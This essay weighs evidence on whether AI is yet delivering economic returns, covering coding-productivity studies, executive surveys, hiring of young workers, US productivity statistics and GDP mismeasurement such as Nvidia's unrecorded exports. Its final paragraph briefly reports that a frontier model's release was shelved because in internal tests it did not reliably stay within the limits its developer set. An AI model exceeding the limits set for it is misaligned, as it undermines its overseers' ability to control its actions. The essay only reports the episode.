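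Gains that shrink at each stage suggest that AI's capabilities have limited value if people would have to do the later work however good the AI was. For example, a customer may need a month to decide which features to buy. Other bottlenecks result from the AI's own deficiencies. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer says that people have to do some technical and mechanical tasks because AI isn't good at them.

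There is also evidence that earlier models were holding developers back. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off, but it rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, had no such rise. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice, at least for writing code.

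### More apps, but no more use

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and there was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

But people didn't use more new software. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

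The researchers go too far in concluding that the extra apps didn't help people find software that suited them better. If the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. Some people may have switched to an app they liked more, which would benefit them without increasing total use.

The missing users could mean that the new apps are bad, which would point to something AI still does poorly. They could also mean that people have no time for more apps, which would make this a case of limited value. The paper can't separate these explanations. A lag is also possible, because the data cover barely a year of agents and a good app may take more than three months to become known. An app store could learn more by showing a random selection of new apps to equal numbers of people and counting how many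 keep using each one.

Public app stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. If an insurer uses AI to build a claims system that saves it $1 million a year, the system adds nothing to app store downloads.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company makes customer-support software for other businesses and doesn't limit developers' use of commercial AI tools. The researchers therefore regard the company's results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could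 expect.

Developers started using AI at different times, so they can be compared. Suppose a developer starts in August and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 22. The method attributes four of the six extra pull requests to AI and the other two to whatever affected everybody. This assumes that without AI the developer's output would have changed as much as the others' did. Output was flat before adoption, which supports the assumption, but the estimate would still be too high if people started using AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

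The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI's estimated contribution was a factor of 1.46 in the main analysis. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the AI-related gain came with continued use. The exact size is uncertain, since other statistical methods put the average increase after adoption between 14% and 42%.

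Diffusion lag would produce a gain that grows with use. But three better models came out during the same period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of experience. When they tested for the effect of a made-up model release in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases. The early Claude Code users described above provide better evidence on this point, which suggests that the better models produced much of the gain.

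The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to raise the metric they knew management was watching. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in that metric. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled and those for bug fixes rose 2.6 times, though some of the fixes may have repaired faults that AI had just introduced.

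The AI itself was cheap. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If AI caused the whole increase of 23 pull requests a month, each extra pull request cost about $37 in Claude Code fees. That figure leaves out other AI tools and the time people spent checking the results.

AI helped much less with old code. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, also involved mature projects. The newer projects use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. But if AI struggles with old code because it can't work out why developers wrote it that way, that is a hidden deficiency that matters to any firm whose main product is old.

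### Who checks the code

Reviewing became the bottleneck at this company. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

The company coped mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Human review was therefore less of a constraint than the weak-links model suggests, because a firm willing to take more risk could partly bypass it. A bank or a hospital might be unwilling to take that risk, or its regulator might not allow it.

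Skipping review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They attracted slightly more comments but didn't need more rounds of revision. The delay therefore seems to come more from waiting for reviewers than from widespread rewriting of bad code, which favours limited value over hidden deficiency as an explanation.

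Volunteers seem to check even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

The study found that pull requests doubled, but it has no data on the company's sales or profits, so AI could have doubled the number of features without any customer paying more.

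### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the four-country survey in which about nine in ten respondents saw no effect on productivity. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who can in principle see their firm's sales and costs. In the United States and Britain, the survey teams first telephoned respondents to confirm who they were, and didn't pay them to take part. This avoids a common problem with paid online surveys, where many supposed executives are impostors.

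The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% in three years, averaged over all firms. If we count the 89% who reported no effect as zero, the other 11% must have reported an average gain of nearly 3%.

A gain of 0.3% would be hard to notice. In a firm of 200 people, it equals a little over half of one person's work, and normal changes in sales would easily hide it. The survey also defined productivity as sales per employee, which doesn't rise if staff use the time they save to go home earlier, or if the firm passes its savings on to customers. The answers are good evidence that few firms had seen a large gain by January 2026, but weak evidence that AI had done nothing useful.

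The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all, according to an abstract by Yotzov and colleagues. Even if AI doubled someone's productivity for those 1.5 hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. Low use therefore explains small gains. People may use AI so little because they haven't learned how, or because they tried it and it didn't help.

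The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the past gain. American executives expected 2.25%. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. But employees in a separate American survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

The executives' forecast specifies the type, size and timing of the return, so people can check it around the end of 2028, but the executives' optimism is not evidence that the gains will come. If the gain is still 0.3% by then, a lag will be a less plausible explanation.

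### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary more than tenfold across studies. According to Yotzov and colleagues, the US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 5% of firms used AI in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025. Their own figure for a date close to December 2025 is 69%.

Part of the rise in the Census series comes from a change in the question. Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write its adverts could reasonably have said no. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share answering yes jumped from around 10% to about 18%. Only answers to the same question show how fast adoption is growing. With the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis notes in *Preparing workers for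 an uncertain AI future* (2026).

The Census figure is also low because it counts every firm equally, and most firms are small. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the February 2024 figure from 5% to 9%. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so a survey that includes more of them will show higher adoption.

Neither survey's adoption figure measures how intensively a firm uses AI. A company where one manager asks a chatbot for slogans counts the same as one that has handed its customer support to an AI agent. If the Census figure is roughly right, about four-fifths of American firms haven't started using AI, so their lack of returns is weak evidence about what AI can do.

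### Large firms, agents and profits

Low adoption is a weaker explanation for missing returns at large companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among all respondents, eight in ten said that AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit was almost unchanged, at 37%.

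Many more firms are deploying agents, yet no more of them are reporting a profit from AI. This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 40% for agent deployment covers only large firms, while the 37% for profit covers respondents from firms of every size. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 36% of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The profit question also counts any contribution, so the figure wouldn't change if a firm's gain from AI grew from 1% of its profit to 5%.

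A firm can also count as scaling agents even if it uses them in only one department. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Running costs may absorb some of the gain. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that these costs are limiting AI use at several companies.

The flat figure fits a J-curve, because firms that began scaling agents last year would still be paying for the reorganisation. It would also fit a hidden deficiency, if the firms that AI can help had already adopted it and the newcomers were finding that it couldn't do their work. McKinsey could tell these explanations apart by interviewing the same companies again. If the returns are only delayed, companies that began scaling agents in 2025 should report profits well before those that began in 2026.

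### The claim that 95% of firms got nothing

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the MIT research group Project NANDA, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers widely repeated the figure.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. This was not a random sample of firms. If the 5% success rate came from the 52 organisations alone, it would represent two or three of them.

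The definition of success is a bigger problem. The 5% refers to AI tools built for a particular task, and a tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. Most of the 95% had therefore never run a pilot. One in four of the organisations that did run one succeeded, which isn't a bad rate for new business software.

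The same report found much wider use of general-purpose chatbots, which about 40% of organisations had deployed. It treated them mainly as an aid to individual workers, not as a source of company profit. But a firm whose lawyers save an hour a day with ChatGPT is benefiting, even if its finance department can't identify the gain.

In the interviews, users complained that the tools didn't remember feedback or adapt to the way their company worked, which resembles Patel's argument that AI can't learn on the job. These complaints are evidence that the tools had a hidden deficiency in early 2025, but they are no basis for estimating how many firms profit from AI, especially in late 2026.

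### Pay and hours in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' answers about chatbots to government records of their pay and hours, rather than relying on executives' impressions. Their study covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

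Humlum's research found that effects on earnings and hours up to 2024 were close to zero, precisely enough to rule out average changes above 2%. Users reported saving some time. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, describes what appears to be the same research and gives the saving as 2.8%, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Humlum was surprised that earnings and hours hadn't moved, given how fast people had taken up AI.

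Time savings this small were unlikely to change wages noticeably. If workers turned all of the saved time into extra output and employers passed half of the gain on as pay, wages would rise by 1.4%, which the study might not have detected. The records also don't show what anyone produced, so a worker who used the 13 minutes to answer more emails would look the same as one who took a longer break.

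The Danish study therefore rules out large effects on pay and hours from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. It doesn't show whether the time savings were small because the chatbots weren't good enough or because people used them for only a few tasks, and it ended before coding agents became widely used.

### Young workers

American payroll records show a larger change, but only for some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied data from ADP, a payroll company. According to Yotzov and colleagues, they estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their estimate of the gap to 19% and found no widespread displacement.

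The decline is relative, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost. If employment of young people grew by 5% in the least exposed jobs and fell by 12% in the most exposed, the relative decline would be 16%. Young workers in the most exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce. If they made up 2% of a firm's staff, a 16% fall would remove about 0.3% of the firm's jobs, which is consistent with nine in ten executives reporting no effect on employment.

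Critics object that young people's job prospects worsened for other reasons. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before many firms were using generative AI. The Stanford researchers partly addressed this objection by comparing jobs within the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze wouldn't count as an effect of AI. This comparison doesn't rule out shocks that affect only some occupations. When borrowing becomes expensive, a company may cancel a new software project and hire fewer junior programmers, while still needing as many receptionists.

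The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. This makes widespread replacement of workers unlikely. It doesn't refute the payroll finding, because a broad average can hide a problem for recent graduates, and people who have never had a job in an occupation don't count as unemployed from it.

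If AI did cause the fall, that would be evidence that employers were substituting it for young workers, which would be difficult with a seriously deficient system. It wouldn't show that they were getting a return. A firm gains if AI does junior employees' work for less money, but not if senior staff have to work late to finish it. Some employers may also have stopped recruiting graduates because they expect next year's model to do the work, which would reduce employment before AI had done any of it.

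## Productivity figures and what national accounts miss

A country's productivity figures cover the firms that profit from AI as well as those that waste money on it or don't use it. They should also reflect gains that a study of one company would miss, such as an hour a week saved by workers in thousands of small offices. If AI is already making the United States much more productive, output per hour should be growing unusually fast.

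### The official figures

US output per hour grew by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Headlines gave 3.6%, which is an annualised rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9% in three months, and would rise by 3.6% in a year at that pace. The Tribune reports that output grew at an annualised 3.7% while hours worked grew by only 0.1%. These figures cover nonfarm businesses, which produce roughly three-quarters of GDP.

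The Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to publish a revised figure for productivity growth on 8 December 2026, and it will probably be higher. The Commerce Department has raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it had thought (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses and the estimate of hours doesn't change, annualised productivity growth would rise to about 4.8%, and growth over the year to about 2.4%.

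Revisions of this size are common. The table shows how estimates of annualised growth changed for four recent quarters.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The revisions for 2025 come from The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, CME Group's *US* and FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The revision for 2026 comes from Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

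Annualising quarterly growth magnifies small errors. If statisticians overestimate one quarter's output by 0.25%, annualised growth looks a percentage point too high in that quarter and a point too low in the next. Growth over four quarters is steadier. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) initially reported annualised growth of 4.9%, but growth of 1.9% over the year.

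### Brynjolfsson's harvest

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. He said the US had entered a harvest phase, in which it collects the returns on its earlier investment in AI.

Later official figures for 2025 are lower, but how much lower depends on the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, very close to Brynjolfsson's number, and then cut it to 2.5%. Its estimate of growth from the 2024 average to the 2025 average was 2.2% at first and 2.1% after revision.

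Growth from the end of one year to the end of the next can differ a lot from growth in the annual average, even when both are correct. Suppose productivity is 100 in every quarter of 2024, stays at 100 for the first half of 2025, and is 104 for the second half. It is 4% higher at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2024, but its average for 2025 is only 2% higher than its average for 2024. Someone who compares Brynjolfsson's 2.7% with the official 2.1% may therefore be comparing two different measures of growth.

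A harvest should make productivity grow faster, though, and faster growth is hard to see in either measure. Average productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group, so growth slowed in 2025. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth over the year to the second quarter at 2.2%. The figure for the third quarter is 2.1%.

US growth of about 2% is still faster than before the pandemic. The Tribune gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. But the period since late 2019 began three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth in the past year was about average for that period.

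Revisions have also raised the growth estimates for this whole period. The Productivity Institute, a research organisation, put average growth between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025 at 2.0%. Another year at 2.1% would have left that average almost unchanged, so most of the rise to 2.2% must come from new estimates of earlier years. Anyone who decided in 2025 that AI had had no effect was using figures that were too low. The current figures may be too high, which could mislead anyone who concludes from them in 2026 that AI has had an effect.

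### Other reasons for productivity to rise

Slow hiring is one possible cause. Reuters' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November while unemployment fell. This can happen because more people are retiring and the government is restricting immigration. Economists think the country now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with growth in its working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024.

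A shrinking workforce can raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 of output an hour and ten produce $50, for an average of $95. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises to about $97.40, a gain of 2.5%. Something similar may happen when immigration restrictions reduce the number of people in low-paid jobs, or when companies stop hiring beginners.

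Strong demand can also raise productivity for a while. A half-empty restaurant can serve more meals without hiring another cook. Reuters says consumer spending and heavy investment in AI are supporting demand, while uncertainty makes companies reluctant to fill vacancies. With more customers and few new staff, output per hour rises even if nobody uses AI at work.

Tariffs can distort the figures for a few quarters. Importers rushed goods into the country in early 2025 before new tariffs took effect. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, but may not immediately record the same goods in companies' warehouses, so growth can look too low during the rush and too high afterwards. This could help explain some of the large swings in 2025, but not several years of faster growth.

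These causes aren't all independent of AI, since some of the uncertainty that Reuters describes is about AI. Labour's share of output also fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune says is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Replacing workers with AI would reduce this share, but so would prices rising faster than pay.

### How large an AI effect would have to be

Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Assume that it has a standard deviation of one percentage point, which means that about two-thirds of years fall within a point of the average. The average of several years varies less, in proportion to the square root of their number. For an AI effect to be twice as large as this remaining variation, which is a common standard for statistical evidence,

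years of data needed = (2 × standard deviation / AI's effect on annual growth)²

| AI's effect on annual growth | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points, as in Acemoglu's first estimate | about 800 |
| 0.3 points, near the European Central Bank's figure for fast adoption | about 44 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 1.4 points, about the size of the acceleration in the 1990s | 2 |

If the standard deviation is 1.5 points instead, all these waits are more than twice as long. The calculation also assumes that researchers know what growth would have been without AI, which they don't. Average growth has changed by more than a point between decades for other reasons. Even if growth clearly increased, researchers would need evidence linking the increase to AI.

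The interpretation of the latest figures depends heavily on how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth or adds nothing. If growth without AI would average 1.5%, as it did from 2007 to 2019, a year of 2.1% growth is about 1.2 times as likely if AI is helping, which raises the observer's belief in an AI effect from 50% to 54%. If growth without AI would average 2.2%, the same year lowers that belief to 46%.

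National productivity figures therefore can't yet rule out a useful contribution from AI, but they count against a very large one. If AI were adding five percentage points a year to productivity growth, the rest of the economy's productivity would have to be falling by about 3% a year.

### Building AI and using it

Industry figures are more informative because they can show where productivity is rising. The Tribune reports that manufacturing output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so most of the gain came from other industries. This pattern would be expected if AI mainly helped with office work, but one quarter is too short to support much of a conclusion, and many other things affect productivity in those industries.

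Bontadini and colleagues find that, over a longer period, making and using software accounted for about half of US labour productivity growth and about half of its acceleration after 2017. Industries that produce software make up only around 6% of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity.

This acceleration started years before generative AI, so AI can't have caused all of it. It also came disproportionately from software companies, whereas a broad return on AI would show up among their customers. If an AI company's programmers become twice as productive, the software industry's figures improve, but an insurer that buys the software may process claims no faster than before.

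Cloud computing makes it harder to tell which industries use computing capital. If an accounting firm buys a server, statisticians record an investment and count the server as the firm's capital. If the firm rents computing power from a cloud company instead, statisticians record the rent as an ordinary running cost and count the server as the cloud company's capital. Bontadini and colleagues argue that industry figures therefore overstate the capital income earned by software companies and understate the capital that their customers use.

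Building data centres also adds to GDP before anyone uses them. So if income is missing from GDP, it matters whether that income comes from selling AI equipment or from using the equipment to do other work better.

### Imported equipment

US investment in computing equipment has reached about $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). GDP has grown much less than this might suggest because most of the equipment comes from abroad. In simplified form,

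GDP = domestic spending + exports − imports

If an American company spends $50,000 on a server made entirely in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company, domestic spending and imports both rise by $50,000, so GDP doesn't change. This is correct, because nobody in the United States made the server. If the server later helps an American firm produce more, that extra output will count toward GDP.

Imports therefore explain why an enormous investment boom has had a modest effect on GDP, but this isn't mismeasurement. They also don't explain why firms that use AI aren't producing much more.

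### Nvidia's missing income

A real error occurs when the imported server contains American work. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, Nvidia designs a chip in the United States, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it, and sells it abroad to a server builder for $40,000. The builder then sells a server containing the chip to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, so GDP should rise by that amount.

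| Entry in the accounts | What it should be | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre's owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Statisticians miss the export because customs officers record goods that cross the US border, and Nvidia sells the chip while it is already abroad. There is also no payment for intellectual property to record, because Nvidia doesn't license its design to the manufacturer. A separate category covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad, but only if they stay in the same condition. Nvidia's chips don't qualify because its contractors turn bare pieces of silicon into finished chips before Nvidia sells them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, told Epoch AI that neither customs documents nor other sources provide the information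 it would need.

Many American companies manufacture abroad without causing this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone, it pays the manufacturer's price and then adds its markup in the United States, so GDP includes the markup. With Nvidia's chips, the markup is already in the import price.

Epoch AI estimates that the missing income has made recent US GDP growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low. For example, the estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.5%, so the true figure would be about 1.8%. If the same amount is missing from the output of nonfarm businesses, their productivity growth over the latest year should be about 2.5% instead of 2.1%.

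Nobody can observe the missing exports directly, so the estimate uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a substitute. The estimate could be too high, because Nvidia may import some chips at cost, or too low, because profit leaves out some of the work Nvidia does in the United States. But the basic accounting argument is convincing. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's markup out of its GDP, so no country counts it.

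Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up wages, profits and taxes, and it includes the Nvidia profit that GDP misses. GDI was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, even though including that profit would tend to make it higher. Epoch AI attributes this to other problems, such as people not reporting all their income. Nvidia's missing income is therefore large for a single company but well within the usual errors in measuring the economy.

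If Nvidia's profit stayed at its present level, GDP would still be too low every year, but growth would be about right. If its profit kept growing exponentially, growth would be understated by almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. International guidelines from 2025 call for counting these sales as exports, but the BEA took five years to adopt the previous set, so a correction could take a while. Earlier plans met objections that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

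All of this missing income comes from building AI. Nvidia earns it when a data centre buys a chip, whether the chip then helps cure a disease or sits idle.

### AI output growing by 2,000% a year

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a much larger estimate: quality-adjusted US AI output grew by almost 2,300% in both 2024 and 2025. Spending on the computing behind it grew by about 144% a year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025.

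Most of the difference comes from falling prices. For a given score on standard tests, the price of a token (a word or part of one) fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as many answers of the same quality. Spending on running the models rose about 2.4-fold, so the number of answers rose about 39-fold. Training new models, which the paper assumes uses half of all computing power, grew more slowly and lowered the combined figure.

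Korinek and McKelvey also imagine AI as a separate country that imports electricity and labour and exports its services. This country's GDP would have been about $250 billion in 2025, roughly the same as the revenue of US passenger airlines. If all the improvement in quality passed directly into final goods and services, it would have added as much as 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025.

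That is an upper bound, and the true figure is probably much lower. A law firm that already uses AI to read every contract once won't get 16 times the benefit from having it read each one 16 times. People use the most valuable answers first, so later ones add less. The paper also acknowledges that test scores may improve without making the answers more useful.

Most AI is also an input that businesses buy to make something else. Suppose a law firm spends $10,000 on AI and sells $1 million of services to the public. GDP includes the $1 million. If statisticians decide that the firm's $10,000 bought 16 times as much AI as last year, they have to increase both the AI company's output and the law firm's inputs. The two changes cancel, and real GDP stays the same until the law firm produces more or better services for its clients. Better price indexes would change real GDP for AI that consumers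 buy or companies export, and for the training of new models, which counts as investment.

Korinek and McKelvey worry that mismeasurement could become large enough to change headline GDP much, though they don't claim it already is. Computers and the internet mostly helped people do their work, so people's time and attention limited the gains that statisticians could miss. If AI replaces people in more and more jobs, that limit could disappear.

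### Dark output

*AI Dark Output*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that official statistics will fail to record work as AI takes it over. It uses "dark output" to mean anything valuable that AI produces but these statistics miss or badly distort. Some of this output replaces work people used to be paid for, and the rest is work nobody would have paid a person to do.

The first kind can happen when households stop buying a service. Suppose 1,000 people a year each pay a lawyer $150 for a simple will, and then 800 of them switch to a chatbot that charges 50 cents. Spending on lawyers' wills falls from $150,000 to $30,000. People still get 1,000 wills, but statisticians don't count wills. They estimate the quantity of legal services by dividing spending by a price index. If the index tracks only what lawyers charge, recorded output falls by 80%. Lawyers' average price may even rise,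 because they are left with the complicated cases.

Another of the firm's examples is less convincing. A company stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the same work itself with $10 of AI, and SemiAnalysis says that GDP falls by $9,990. That would be wrong if the company sells the same goods at the same prices as before. If a shoe company saves this money, the human resources firm's contribution to GDP falls by $10,000, but the shoe company's rises by $9,990 and the AI company's by $10, so total GDP doesn't change. If the human resources staff then find other work, GDP rises and the gain shows up in the figures.

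Dark output of this kind is therefore mainly a problem for services that households buy. Even for those services, the people who saved $149.50 on a will can spend the money on something that statisticians measure well, and the lawyers can work for other clients.

The second kind of dark output is harder to measure. If the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a researcher may have AI write one before every project. If the researcher knows what they are getting, each extra review must be worth at least $2 to them, but less than $2,000, or they would have paid for it before. Valuing the extra reviews at the old price would therefore greatly exaggerate the gain. If the reviews help a company design a better product, that benefit should eventually appear in its sales.

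SemiAnalysis looks for indirect signs of dark output. It points out that 37% of the tokens in one Anthropic dataset went to computing and mathematical work, although software investment's contribution to GDP hasn't risen above its earlier trend. Programmers could be producing valuable software that the statistics miss, or a lot of code that isn't worth much. Heavy use of AI with no recorded return fits both explanations equally well, though the flat downloads of new apps give some support to the second.

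SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could substantially help with or take over. The firm says the figure isn't an estimate of missing output. Most of the evidence it has collected shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them, and it hasn't seen what it considers the best evidence that AI can take over a task, such as an insurer agreeing to cover the AI's mistakes.

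### Benefits that nobody pays for

GDP leaves out most of the value people get from free chatbots, just as it leaves out cooking and childcare at home. Statisticians chose to define GDP this way long before AI existed.

The benefit of free AI that GDP misses could be large without adding much to growth. Suppose 150 million Americans would each have to be paid $500 a year to give up free AI. The total benefit would be $75 billion a year, or about a quarter of 1% of GDP. Counting it would have added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth over the four years since ChatGPT came out. These numbers are invented, but they show that people would have to value free AI much more than this for it to raise growth noticeably.

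Korinek and McKelvey partly avoid this problem because they measure the computing power that AI companies use, whether or not the customer pays. But computing power is a cost of providing AI, so it doesn't measure how much users benefit. A thousand people asking a chatbot for silly poems may use as much of it as a thousand people asking for help with their taxes.

### Is the missing value large enough?

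Economists had a similar argument about computers and the internet. Some thought measured productivity growth had slowed after 2004 only because statisticians were missing the value of free digital services. In 2017 Chad Syverson tested this by asking whether the uncounted value could be as large as the missing output. Korinek and McKelvey report that he and an earlier group of researchers found real mismeasurement, but it was too small to explain the slowdown and didn't match its pattern across countries.

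The same test requires a figure for how much growth AI was expected to bring. Suppose it was expected to add one percentage point to annual growth, somewhat less than the acceleration of the 1990s. In a US economy of about $31 trillion, that is an extra $310 billion of output in the first year, $620 billion in the second, and so on.

An uncounted benefit has to keep growing to fill this gap. SemiAnalysis gives the example of research and development, which US statisticians started treating as investment in 2013. This added about $3.6 trillion to total output for the 1990s, but the increase was so even across the decade that growth rates hardly changed.

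Nvidia's missing income, at 0.3 points a year, would fill nearly a third of the gap, and it has grown at the right time. But if the forecast was that AI would make lawyers and accountants more productive, a chip designer's profit is the wrong kind of return. The missing income also can't explain small gains in Europe, because it belongs in American GDP.

At its upper bound of 4 points a year, the quality adjustment could easily fill the one-point gap, since only a quarter of the measured improvement would have to reach final goods and services. But there is no good evidence that this much does, and Korinek and McKelvey themselves say that AI has so far affected people's economic welfare only modestly.

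Dark output would need to grow implausibly fast to supply $310 billion in one year. AI would have to take over about a fifth of the $1.5 trillion of exposed work, and all of that output would have to disappear from the statistics. If households bought only a third of these services and businesses bought the rest, AI would have to take over about three-fifths of the exposed work in a single year, which would be hard to miss in the employment figures.

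Free use falls even further short of explaining the missing growth. The benefit to each of 150 million users would have to rise by about $2,000 every year to make up the difference. That could happen if free AI replaced expensive services such as private tutoring or medical advice on a large scale, but people would then be spending noticeably less on tutors and doctors.

These errors could add up. With 0.3 points from Nvidia, a little from free use and perhaps a few tenths from better AI that consumers buy, true growth might be half a point higher than the official figure. That would be enough to hide a modest AI boom, but not the growth people expect from AI that can do most office work.

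Errors in GDP also cannot explain why most executives see no gain from AI in their own firms. Companies count their own sales and employees, and neither count depends on how the government records a chip sold in Taiwan.

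## Signs that returns are about to arrive

Someone who accepts that most firms have gained little from AI so far can still expect large gains soon. The small gains don't support that forecast by themselves, because deficient AI would also produce small gains. Evidence of a temporary obstacle to sales, or of large returns among the people best placed to use AI, would support it better. In 2026 AI companies kept some models off the market and ran short of computing power. They also used their own models heavily, and investors committed enormous sums to data centres.

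### Models that few people can buy

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding software security flaws. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules for cybersecurity, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

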